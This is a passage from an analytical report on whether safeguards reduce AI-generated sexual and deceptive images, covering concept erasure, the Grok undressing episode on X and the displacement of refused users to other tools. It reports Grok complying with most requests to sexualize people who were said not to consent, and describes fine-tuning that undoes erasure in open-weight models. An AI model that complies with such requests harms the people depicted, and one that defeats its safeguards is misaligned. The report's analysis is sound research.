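The first term, *L*_max, is the negative of the model's error on the unwanted pictures, so reducing it increases the error. This alone would spoil the final picture but could leave useful information in the model's intermediate results, and later training might use it to recover the concept. The second term, *L*_noise, measures how far those intermediate results are from random noise, so reducing it scrambles them. The number *β* sets the balance between the two terms.

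Abdalla and colleagues then tried to teach the protected model sexual content and checked it after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 training steps. It produced noise or failed pictures each time, and it could still learn a harmless subject. A model protected with ESD relearned the sexual content, while an earlier protective method blocked it but also made the model bad at learning anything else. The protection was less complete for artists' styles. After about 600 steps the model began to copy individual training pictures, though it still couldn't apply Van Gogh's style to a cat.

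This is the most encouraging result for open-weight models, but it comes from tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, using a few dozen sexual pictures and protecting one concept at a time. Abdalla and colleagues don't claim full immunity and expect that more sophisticated training might get around the protection. A run of 2,500 steps is also short, and can finish in well under an hour on one graphics card. Creţu and colleagues propose a much higher standard for open-weight models, under which restoring a capability should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch, or 150,000 hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

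### Cost and durability compared with an attached filter

| Method | Cost to the developer | How to correct a mistake | What undoes it on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached filter | A check on every request or picture | Replace the filter | Switching it off |
| Data filtering | Scoring the whole collection before training | Train again, or erase the concept afterwards | Fine-tuning on the missing content |
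| Concept erasure | A short training run | Another short run | Fine-tuning, sometimes even on unrelated pictures |
| Tamper-resistant training | A longer and more delicate run for each concept | Another run | Longer fine-tuning, with an unknown limit |

On a home computer, all three changes to the model last longer than an attached filter, because retraining takes more time and knowledge than switching something off. But only one person has to retrain the model and share the result. An hour's delay might deter a curious teenager working alone, but it does little once people can download a retrained version. Changing the model therefore protects people best when hosting sites also refuse to carry versions that undo the change.

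A hosted model is better protected, since most users can't alter its weights. The main threat to its safeguards may be the company's own updates. Suriyakumar and colleagues' results imply that a company that erases a concept from a model should test for it again after updating the model. The company also needs content filters, because neither data filtering nor erasure eliminated unsafe pictures in any of the broader tests. The filters will have fewer violations to catch, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, as OpenAI's thinking mode showed.

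A filter attached to a model can allow exceptions, such as a swastika in a history poster, but a model can't draw that poster if the symbol has been fully removed from its weights. Removing a concept from the weights makes most sense when nearly every use of it is harmful, or when a developer is about to publish the weights and won't be able to restrict the model afterward.

Neither method works well against deceptive pictures. A fake photo of a politician taking a bribe contains a politician, a handshake and an envelope, and no developer would want a model that couldn't draw handshakes or envelopes. The developer could erase the politician from the model, but would have to do the same for every other public figure. Even then, a user of an editing model could still upload a photograph of the politician.

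## Does harmful output fall when a company tightens its filter?

The direct test is to count a product's harmful images before and after the company tightens its filter. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most hosted generators show each image only to the person who requested it. Grok was an exception in the winter of 2025–26. It posts images on X as public replies, so researchers and journalists could collect them while the company was changing the rules.

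### What X changed, and when

Grok could already make adult images before December 2025. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's own website that August, and that in December a growing number of X users asked the public Grok account to undress people. On 28 December the account posted an apology for sexualized images of two young girls.

X then made such requests easier by letting users ask Grok to edit photos posted on the platform. The feature launched on 29 December, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Two days later Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), counted 311,762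 Grok images in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. Output rose fourteenfold with no reported loosening of the checks on that date. Publicity alone can apparently change the number of harmful pictures a great deal, so it is harder to credit a filter when the number falls.

X's first restriction, on 8 January (9 January in some accounts), was to reserve image generation for paying subscribers. In theory, the company can identify people more easily if it has their card details. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert quoted in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), doubted this because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. A paywall is also not a content filter, because it does not block subscribers' requests based on what they contain.

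The second restriction did concern content. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The measures applied to subscribers too. X also stopped users from generating such pictures of real people on the platform in countries where they are illegal.

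### Three counts of the flood

Three groups measured what Grok was posting before the restrictions. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected images for AI Forensics. Conger and colleagues made a separate count, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate and disinformation.

| Count | Dates | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
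| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, drawn at random from 4.6 million | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% |

All three used AI to classify the pictures. Bouchaud had one of Google's Gemini models label each image and then checked 100 by hand, a sample large enough to confirm the 53% figure to within about ten percentage points. Conger and colleagues used one model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reviewed a selection themselves. CCDH counted a picture as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

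The results agree more closely than the last column suggests. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, and 81% of 53% is 43%, close to the Times figure. CCDH's share is higher partly because CCDH also counted men and children and included a wider range of pictures. When applied to the total number of images, the Times estimate gives 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, and CCDH's gives about 3 million sexualized images of all kinds in eleven days.

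CCDH's most widely repeated figure, about 23,000 sexualized images of apparent children, rests on far fewer pictures. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. CCDH found 101 such images in its sample, and each sampled image stands for about 231 on X, which gives an estimate of 23,338. Another random sample would have contained a slightly different number. For a count this small, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 times its square root:

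1.96 × √101 ≈ 19.7 images in the sample

19.7 × 231 ≈ 4,500 images on X

The estimate therefore ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. The data don't support that claim, because the true number could be lower and some sexualized pictures of children in swimwear may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

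The margin of error covers only random sampling error. If the reviewers misjudged the age of 20 of the 101 people, the estimate would shift by another 4,600. For the 3 million figure, the sampling error is only about 1%, so the definition of "sexualized" matters much more.

CCDH also did not assess consent. SpaceDaily notes that the CCDH report did not state how many of the images lacked the subject's permission, and Musk's own bikini picture would have met the definition. Bouchaud's data suggest that consent was often missing, since 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok came from someone other than the original post's author. But those replies included questions and other requests as well as image edits, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many pictures were abusive.

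### What made the share fall?

When AI Forensics looked again on 13 and 14 January, people in minimal attire appeared in fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X, down from 53% in the first sample. For every 47 other images, that is a fall from 53 revealing ones to about 5. If the number of other images stayed the same, the number of revealing ones fell by roughly 90%.

AI Forensics doesn't give the size of the second sample, so outsiders can't calculate its margin of error. But if the true figure were 53%, a sample would be very unlikely to show less than 10% unless it contained only a handful of pictures.

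The timing is a bigger reason to doubt that the rule on revealing clothing caused the fall. X announced the rule on 14 January, when AI Forensics had already begun to see the lower figure. X may have switched on its new checks before announcing them, which would be consistent with its wording, "we have implemented". AI Forensics concluded only that the fall suggested some safeguards were in place.

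Other things had changed since New Year. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and users may have been tiring of the joke. Musk had warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which may have deterred some users. If X had begun deleting sexualized pictures faster, that would also have lowered the share that researchers could collect. There was no comparison group, such as users whom X left unrestricted, to separate these effects from that of the restrictions.

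The paywall is the most obvious rival explanation, and one of AI Forensics' figures helps to test it. Verified users, who are roughly the paying ones, made 22% of the generations before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose the paywall caused the whole fall by leaving only people with more innocent tastes. Then paying users' pictures must have been no more than 10% revealing to begin with. For the overall share to reach 53%, the share *f* among free users would have to satisfy

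0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × *f* = 53%,

which gives *f* ≈ 65%. Nobody has published the share for each group, but so wide a gap between people who pay about eight dollars a month and people who don't seems unlikely. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, was among the targets, and she told Nolan that many of the accounts attacking her were already verified. So some new check on content, announced or not, probably accounts for much of the fall in the share.

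The paywall may have greatly reduced the number of revealing pictures, even if it left their share unchanged. AI Forensics published no count for mid-January, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose Grok was posting 1,000 pictures a day, 530 of them revealing, and that paying users made 22% of the revealing pictures and 22% of the rest. With no other change, the paywall cuts the revealing pictures from 530 to 117 and leaves their share at 53%. A filter that then lowers the share to 10% cuts them from 117 to about 11. The paywall removes 413 revealing pictures and the filter about 106, but only the filter changes the share. If X had introduced the filter first, it would have removed about 478 and the paywall about 41. The total reduction is the same in either order, so there is no single correct way to divide it between the two measures.

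A count of bikinis and underwear might also miss some harmful pictures. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A user could often still embarrass someone with these pictures.

Fontana and colleagues did account for consent in their 3% estimate for February and March. But because they counted conversations and used a narrower definition, the fall from 53% to 3% doesn't measure an improvement. It is consistent with the other evidence that the flood of harmful images on X had subsided but not stopped.

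### The app and the website

X's restrictions covered only part of Grok. The standalone app still made pictures without a subscription on the day X's paywall took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that the later rule did not cover the app or the website either. Both let users make sexual content in private, and AI Forensics describes the results as far more explicit than anything the Grok account posted on X.

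A person whom the public account refused could therefore open the app instead. The counts on X would then fall even if the person got a more harmful picture. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok, and the great majority showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of the people depicted appeared to be minors. The organization doesn't explain how it chose the conversations, so we can't use them to estimate how common such images are in private use. Nobody outside the company knows whether private use grew after 9 January.

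Nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* by submitting clothed photos of themselves and one another and asking for sexualized or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people in the photos had not agreed, and in some cases that those people were victims of abuse. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. If nothing had changed between the two rounds, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the tests don't establish that Grok had become stricter.

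ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all of the same or nearly identical requests. In one respect this is better evidence than the figures from X, because it compares different products on nearly the same requests. It shows that a hosted system can refuse this kind of edit, but the refusals may have come from the models' own training rather than from filters. Gemini was less strict in a later test. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that it rejected one request but made a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

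### From January to December

In March, a Dutch court had to decide whether xAI's safeguards worked. Offlimits, a Dutch centre that deals with online sexual abuse, had asked it to ban Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that xAI's lawyers argued the company had introduced stringent safeguards by 20 January, a week before Reuters' second round of tests. The companies also sent Offlimits a categorical denial on 9 March, the same day that Offlimits uploaded one photo of a real person and got a sexualized video.

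On 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and barred X from offering Grok on its platform while the violations continued. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The companies had described filters that rejected certain sensitive requests, but they had not shown that the filters were effective.

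One video proves that a safeguard can fail but doesn't show how often it does. The safeguards might have been stopping 99% of requests by then. The failure rate didn't matter to the court, because the companies had claimed that Grok no longer produced such images and a single example was enough to cast doubt on that. The court also noted that xAI argued both that generating CSAM was now impossible and that nobody could guarantee complete prevention.

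Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Some may predate the restrictions, since a filter on new requests doesn't remove existing images. On X, 29% of the sexualized images of children that CCDH identified in its sample were still accessible on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that some images stayed available at their direct URLs after X had removed the posts.

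Regulators can demand the internal records that would answer the question, but they have published no figures from them. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued a provisional finding. Ofcom can regulate Grok's use on X, which is also the best-studied part of Grok. It cannot investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images because, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February, British online safety law mostly doesn't cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one person in private.

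The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. If so, X had very few safeguards in January, and almost any check would have produced a large improvement. A company that already blocks most violations should expect a much smaller drop in harmful output when it tightens its filter.

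In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under consumer protection laws (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). They allege that the company misled the public about Grok's safety and kept its safeguards weak to attract users. The company replied that the people responsible had worked hard to get around the safeguards on Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making pictures and videos, and that it had acted promptly to tighten them (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). AI Forensics found that on X, at least, simple requests had worked without users needing to get around any safeguards.

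In July xAI also sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The company reports AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but Harrison Dupré writes that the center has complained that more than 90% of these reports lack the information needed to act on them. This weakens the case for the paywall as a way to catch offenders, regardless of how it affected the number of images.

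### Microsoft Designer and the Taylor Swift images

An earlier episode looks similar, but there is much less data on it. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. 404 Media traced them to an online group whose members used Designer, Microsoft's hosted image generator, among other tools. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, but it strengthened its prompt check. 404 Media then reported that requests that had worked before no longer did.

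That is evidence that Microsoft closed a particular gap, but it doesn't show whether Designer then produced fewer fake nudes overall. Designer's users made their pictures in private, so outsiders couldn't count them as they could count Grok's public replies. It is also disputed whether the Swift images came from Designer, since Microsoft never confirmed that they did. A later drop in such images on X would not have shown that Designer was producing fewer of them, because X was removing posts and temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name at about the same time.

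## Do people who are refused go elsewhere?

After Microsoft tightened Designer's filter, anyone who still wanted a fake nude of Taylor Swift could download an open-weight model or pay for a nudify tool. Some critics conclude that one company's filter is pointless as long as an unfiltered tool exists. They assume that nearly everyone who is refused will try another tool and succeed. Whether they do depends on who they are, what picture they want and what alternatives they can find.

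### The arithmetic of displacement

A simple formula shows how much depends on displacement:

harm prevented = *N* · *b* · (1 − *d*)

*N* is the number of attempts to make an abusive picture, *b* is the share the filter blocks, and *d* is the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere. If people make 1,000 attempts and the filter blocks 95% of them, it prevents 95 pictures when *d* is 0.9 and 760 when *d* is 0.2.

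The objection is strictly true only if *d* is 1, but a high *d* makes improving the filter less valuable. If *d* is 0.9, raising the filter's recall from 95% to 99% prevents only four more pictures. Keeping recall at 95% and lowering *d* to 0.8, perhaps by removing some nudify tools from app stores, prevents 95 more.

A refused person succeeds elsewhere only if they look for another tool and then get the picture from it. If half of them look and 40% of those get the picture, *d* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. So evidence that alternatives exist doesn't by itself show that *d* is high.

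The formula has two weaknesses. It counts pictures, and someone who responds to a refusal by learning to run an open-weight model may then make dozens, in which case *d* is greater than 1 and the filter has made things worse. It also treats *N* as fixed, though a convenient tool may lead people to make attempts they would not otherwise have made.

### Did Grok's convenience create new abuse?

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted the images that the Grok account posted on X over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026, before X's first restriction. She identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg article. By her count, the next five sites averaged 79 undressing images an hour.

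The article doesn't make clear whether 79 is the average for each site or for all five together. Grok posted about 17 times as many images as the five sites combined if each averaged 79 an hour (395 in total), or about 85 times as many if 79 is the combined figure. The categories may also differ, since a "sexually suggestive" picture is not necessarily an undressing image. Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualized, compared with 41% to 65% in the other January counts, so her definition may have been broad.

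The comparison also leaves out pictures that nobody posts publicly. A nudify tool usually sends the picture to the customer, while Grok published its pictures as replies on a large social network. So Oh's count can't show that Grok made more fake nudes than the whole nudify industry.

Even so, the gap suggests that many of Grok's users would not have made these pictures without it. Other tools were available before December, and those sites should have been much busier if all of these users had been determined. Grok was free, needed no setup and worked on any photo in a user's feed. Someone who asks for a bikini picture to join in a cruel joke may well give up if the request fails, so *d* is probably low for that person. But we can infer little from this about someone who wants an explicit video of a former partner.

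### Where Civitai's banned models went

In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to depict real people. Its stated reasons included pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The article predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

Users had already begun to save the models. 404 Media later reported that they organized the work on the chat service Discord and built software to upload models to Hugging Face in batches. The reporter found about 5,000 copies there, about a tenth of the at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted.

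A tenth is not an estimate of *d*. The reporter may have missed some copies, and hundreds of people were still looking for more. If volunteers saved the most popular models first, as they would have had good reason to do, a tenth of the files could account for much more than a tenth of the use. The ban also could not remove copies already on people's computers, as Wagner and Cetinic point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

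The copies were harder to find at first. On Hugging Face, they had names like "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name would not turn them up. Users had to use a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new address. That website was public, and when Transformer later looked for the models, finding them "was not difficult".

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) followed a 4chan thread devoted to fake sexual images from June to November 2025. Mentions of models, guides and file-sharing services rose briefly in July and August, which they interpret as possible displacement after the ban. In July one user complained that people now had to make their own celebrity models and that models of two particular women could not be found anywhere.

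By early 2026, the archive was well established. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 1,451 working links to sexual-content models that users had shared on another part of 4chan. Nearly all of the links led to a single archive site, and 63% of the models shared there had been deleted from their original host at least once. Many deleted models therefore survived, but the study can't show what proportion did, because its sample included only working links and would have missed any model that had disappeared completely.

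### What happened when a large forum closed

The best evidence for displacement comes from people who share fake pornography. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove it on request. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down after losing an essential service provider.

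Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on 4chan and two forums they don't name. They counted weekly posts and requests for fakes from November 2024 to September 2025, and also counted new contributors on one or both of the unnamed forums. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the new law and the closure. It combines activity in sections for other kinds of pornography so that the combination closely follows activity in the fake-pornography section before the event. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the event's effect.

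Activity on all three forums stayed at or above the level the method predicted, and the increases lasted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that closing a major site, even with a new law on the way, mostly moved the activity elsewhere.

They measured what the other forums gained but not what disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so their results don't give a value for *d*. If a closed site had carried 100 new fakes a week and the other forums gained 40, activity on those forums would rise even though the total had fallen by 60 a week. Some of the increase may have had other causes. One forum's activity began to rise before the House vote. Civitai announced its ban in the same month as the closure, and video generators were improving. Neither change would have affected ordinary pornography much, so the comparison sections can't fully account for them.

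These people also already had a habit, a supply of pictures and often the skill to make more. MrDeepfakes had fewer than 2,000 contributors who had posted media, and most of them plausibly found another place to post. A teenager whose first request ChatGPT refuses has much less invested. The researchers also found no evidence that the three forums were taking material down, so the study shows what happens when people expect enforcement but it has not yet begun.

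### Does a filter help if other tools remain?

Kamachee and colleagues call the objection the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They answer it mainly for developers who publish video models, but most of their answer also applies to a filter on a hosted generator.

Kamachee and colleagues begin with how people behave when something becomes harder to get, using online piracy as their main example. They cite research finding that removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though anyone who searched hard enough could still find pirated copies. Many casual users apparently don't search very hard. Kamachee and colleagues expect the same of people who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), many of whom are teenagers with little technical skill.

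The comparison with piracy is useful but loose. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no lawful version of a fake nude of a classmate. Changes in film sales can't show whether the lack of a lawful option leads people to give up, which would make filters more effective than measures against piracy, or gives them more reason to keep looking.

Their second argument is that safeguards do more than block individual pictures. A filter can stop a model from producing explicit images by accident and keep abuse from becoming an ordinary feature of popular products. It also makes intent easier to prove, because a person who gets around a safeguard can't easily claim to have made the image by mistake. Lawmakers can also write rules against getting around safeguards. The formula includes none of these effects. They could be large, but Kamachee and colleagues offer no measurements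 of them for image generators.

They also argue that early decisions by large developers are hard to reverse. In March 2022, LAION released the image collection used to train the first Stable Diffusion models. Researchers found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in it in December 2023, and LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had trained models on the original, and people still use those models. If every developer reasons that abuse tools already exist, each will release another, and *d* will rise for everyone else's filters.

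That last point is the strongest of the three, because *d* depends on what companies do. One company's filter may prevent little misuse while ten easy alternatives remain. If nine of the ten then add filters, the first company's filter prevents much more, even though it hasn't changed. A company that judges its filter only by the current *d* ignores how its own choices affect *d* in the future.

There is no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 to make NCII on a large scale, which suggests that OpenAI's safeguards blocked most attempts (*b* was high) or discouraged people from trying (*N* was low). But this doesn't help us estimate *d*, since Stable Diffusion was available within months and many of the same people may have used it instead.

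### Casual and determined offenders

A single value of *d* hides differences between people. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 attempts come from casual users, whose *d* is 0.2, and 400 from determined ones, whose *d* is 0.9. A filter that blocks 95% of both groups' attempts has these effects:

| | Attempts | Blocked | Succeed elsewhere | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 600 | 570 | 114 | 456 |
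| Determined | 400 | 380 | 342 | 38 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 456 | 494 |

The filter prevents about half of the abusive pictures, almost all of which casual users would have made. A critic who studies abuse forums will mostly encounter determined users, whom the filter rarely stops, and may reasonably conclude that filters are useless.

Nobody has measured the real proportions, but schools are a likely place to find casual offenders. Medeiros and colleagues cite a tally showing that since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported pupils using AI to make sexual images of classmates, with at least 600 victims. Thorn's 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 found that 2% admitted to having made such an image of someone. That is about 24 people, too few to show in detail how young offenders behave, and others may not have admitted it. Those who admitted it commonly said they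 found their tools through app stores, search engines or social media.

Finding a tool that way takes very little determination, so *d* may be high even for an impulsive teenager. Nudify tools are also cheap. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image. Medeiros and colleagues mention an investigation that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

The tools' customers also advertise them. Medeiros and colleagues collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content and found 3,683 that mentioned a commercial nudify tool. Two thirds of these contained a referral link, which typically earns the poster free credits when someone signs up or pays. In one small forum, more than 40% of posts and comments mentioned a nudify tool. When the operator of the most-mentioned tool reserved the right to end its rewards and remove users' credits,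 mentions of the tool fell sharply, though some users moved to competitors.

Someone who doesn't want to pay can ask a stranger, but most requests go unanswered. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests on one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026, three quarters of them for pictures of people who were not celebrities. They counted a request as answered if a sexual fake of the same person appeared in the same thread, which happened for 22.6% of requests. In the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, only 62 of 17,702 requests for images (about 0.4%) received one in reply.

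The two rates differ so much partly because the researchers measured different things. Cui and colleagues compared faces, so they could match a picture to a request even if nobody had replied to the request directly. Medeiros and colleagues used only the text of posts and direct replies, and they warn that their software tends to miss things. Both rates are probably too low, but if a refused person's only alternative were to ask on 4chan, *d* would still be well below 0.9.

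A few people post a disproportionate share of the fakes. Cui and colleagues found 61 named users who had each posted at least five. Together they posted about a fifth of the 24,105 images and videos in the sample, and one posted 780. The real concentration may be greater, since most posts were anonymous and the researchers couldn't link them. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found a similar pattern among people who offered payment for content on Civitai before the ban. A fifth of them made about half of all requests, and requests for deepfakes were more concentrated among a few people than other requests were.

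A filter on ChatGPT will hardly affect the person with 780 fakes, who probably doesn't need ChatGPT. Cui and colleagues found that most of the pictures on the board were made with open-weight models, though a few users got such pictures from mainstream services. Prolific makers also take requests, so a casual person who tries and fails to make a picture can still get it from them. Removing these makers could lower *d* for many people at once.

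Users also teach each other to make fakes. Among the named users in Medeiros and colleagues' thread, 71 began posting fakes after first taking part in some other way, and 40 of those had previously exchanged posts with someone who gave technical help. The researchers think this help leads onlookers to make fakes themselves. That may be true, but they don't report how many people received help and never made anything, and people who already intend to make fakes are more likely to ask for instructions.

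A refusal can send someone toward these communities. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) draws on interviews with 28 people who make sexual content with AI. One had been writing stories and poetry with ChatGPT, grew annoyed with its filters, and went looking for communities that made sexual material. This was an ordinary user with a lawful interest. But three of the 28 disclosed that they had made NCII, even though the researchers recruited only from communities that forbid it. Over-refusal can therefore put harmless users in contact with people who know how to make NCII. The study interviewed too few people to show how often this happens.

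The three gave boredom, sexual gratification, status and money as their motives for making NCII. A bored person may be easy to deter, but someone who earns money or status from the pictures has a reason to work around each obstacle.

### Can a warning make people stop?

A trial on Pornhub's British site offers some evidence about what people do after a refusal, though it concerned searches rather than image generation. When someone searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse, the site returned no results, displayed a warning that the material was illegal, and used a chatbot to direct the person to confidential help. Researchers at the University of Tasmania evaluated the trial and found that these searches fell while it ran, from 2022 to 2023, and that most people who saw a warning did not search for such material again in the same visit.

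The evaluation covered only Pornhub, so some of those people may have continued on another site. Others may have typed an ambiguous phrase without seeking abuse material, and would have stopped anyway. Still, the result suggests that not everyone who meets a barrier immediately tries to get around it.

A warning can give people a reason to stop, which a bare refusal doesn't. Stable Diffusion showed a black rectangle and a message suggesting a different prompt, which was practically an invitation to try again. If ChatGPT's newer warning about CSAM persuades some people to stop, *d* falls even if the filter's recall stays the same. OpenAI could test this by comparing what people do after different messages, but it would see only what they do on its own service.

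### Making the alternatives harder to use

Companies other than the image generator's owner can also affect *d*. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the businesses that nudify tools rely on, including cloud hosts, login services and payment processors. The paper cites an estimate that the tools bring in more than $36 million. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to find sellers of such tools and remove them from their networks.

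Pressure from payment companies had already contributed to a rule change at a large host, Civitai's ban. Such pressure doesn't stop volunteers who copy files for free, because they don't need a payment processor. A nudify tool that charges by the image is more vulnerable. Its owners may switch to cryptocurrency, but a 15-year-old who has a debit card may not.

### What the rising totals can show

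Reports of AI-generated abuse have risen very quickly, and critics sometimes treat this as proof that filters don't work. The most dramatic figure comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed. Kamachee and colleagues quote its announcement of a 26,362% rise in photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025. The IWF had found 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025:

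(3,440 − 13) / 13 ≈ 263.62, or 26,362%.

With a base that small, the percentage is very unstable. If analysts had found 20 more videos in 2024, the rise would have been about 10,300%, even with the same number in 2025. The 2025 count of 3,440 videos is more meaningful, and it is serious in itself. It includes only videos the IWF discovered, so it depends partly on where its analysts looked.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The center said that Amazon had sent the vast majority of the 2025 reports after finding abuse material in data it had gathered to train AI models. Those reports mostly concern images that were already online, so they provide very little information about what people were making with image generators.

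Medeiros and colleagues cite a narrower, more useful figure: more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users trying to generate CSAM by uploading images or writing prompts. Even this number is hard to interpret, because a company that blocks an attempt may also report it. A better filter could therefore increase the number of reports while reducing the number of images generated.

A rise in actual abuse wouldn't show that filters had failed either. The number of pictures that people still manage to make is

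*N* · [1 − *b*(1 − *d*)].

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts in a year when no tool has a filter, and get 1,000 pictures. The next year the technology is better and more popular, and they make 5,000 attempts. A filter now blocks 95% of them, and *d* is 0.2. The total is 5,000 × (1 − 0.76) = 1,200 pictures, which is 20% more than the year before but 3,800 fewer than there would have been without the filter.

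The same reasoning applies when total abuse falls. If making fake nude images of strangers goes out of fashion and attempts drop by half, abuse will decline even if the filters have no effect.

To estimate *d* directly, researchers would need to follow people after a refusal. With consent, a study could record whether participants who are refused visit a nudify site in the next few days, and compare them with similar people who are not refused, but few offenders would volunteer. Alternatively, a company could introduce a stricter filter in some regions before others while researchers compared traffic to nudify tools across those regions. If refused users were moving to these tools, traffic should rise first where the filter is stricter. Traffic doesn't measure how many images people make, but this design would at least separate displacement from the general growth in AI use, which the existing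 counts cannot do.

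## Against deceptive images, which does more: filters or provenance marks?

A fake photo of an official burning ballots does most of its damage by deceiving people. A company can use a filter to block such a picture, or it can make the picture and attach a provenance mark, which is signed metadata or a hidden watermark recording that the image came from an AI system. Marks suit this kind of harm better in principle, because they don't block satire or film props and don't require software to guess the user's intent. But a mark helps only if it survives until somebody sees it, and audits suggest that it often doesn't. Most of the evidence on both methods comes from elections.

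### Refusals before the 2024 vote

In the month before the 2024 US election, OpenAI refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates on the two main tickets (Greene et al., 2025). That count doesn't measure how much deception the filter prevented. OpenAI's rules then barred all images of political figures (Michigan Public, 2024), so a request for Kamala Harris as a toy figure counted the same as one for Harris in handcuffs. One person rewording a prompt could also have added dozens of refusals.

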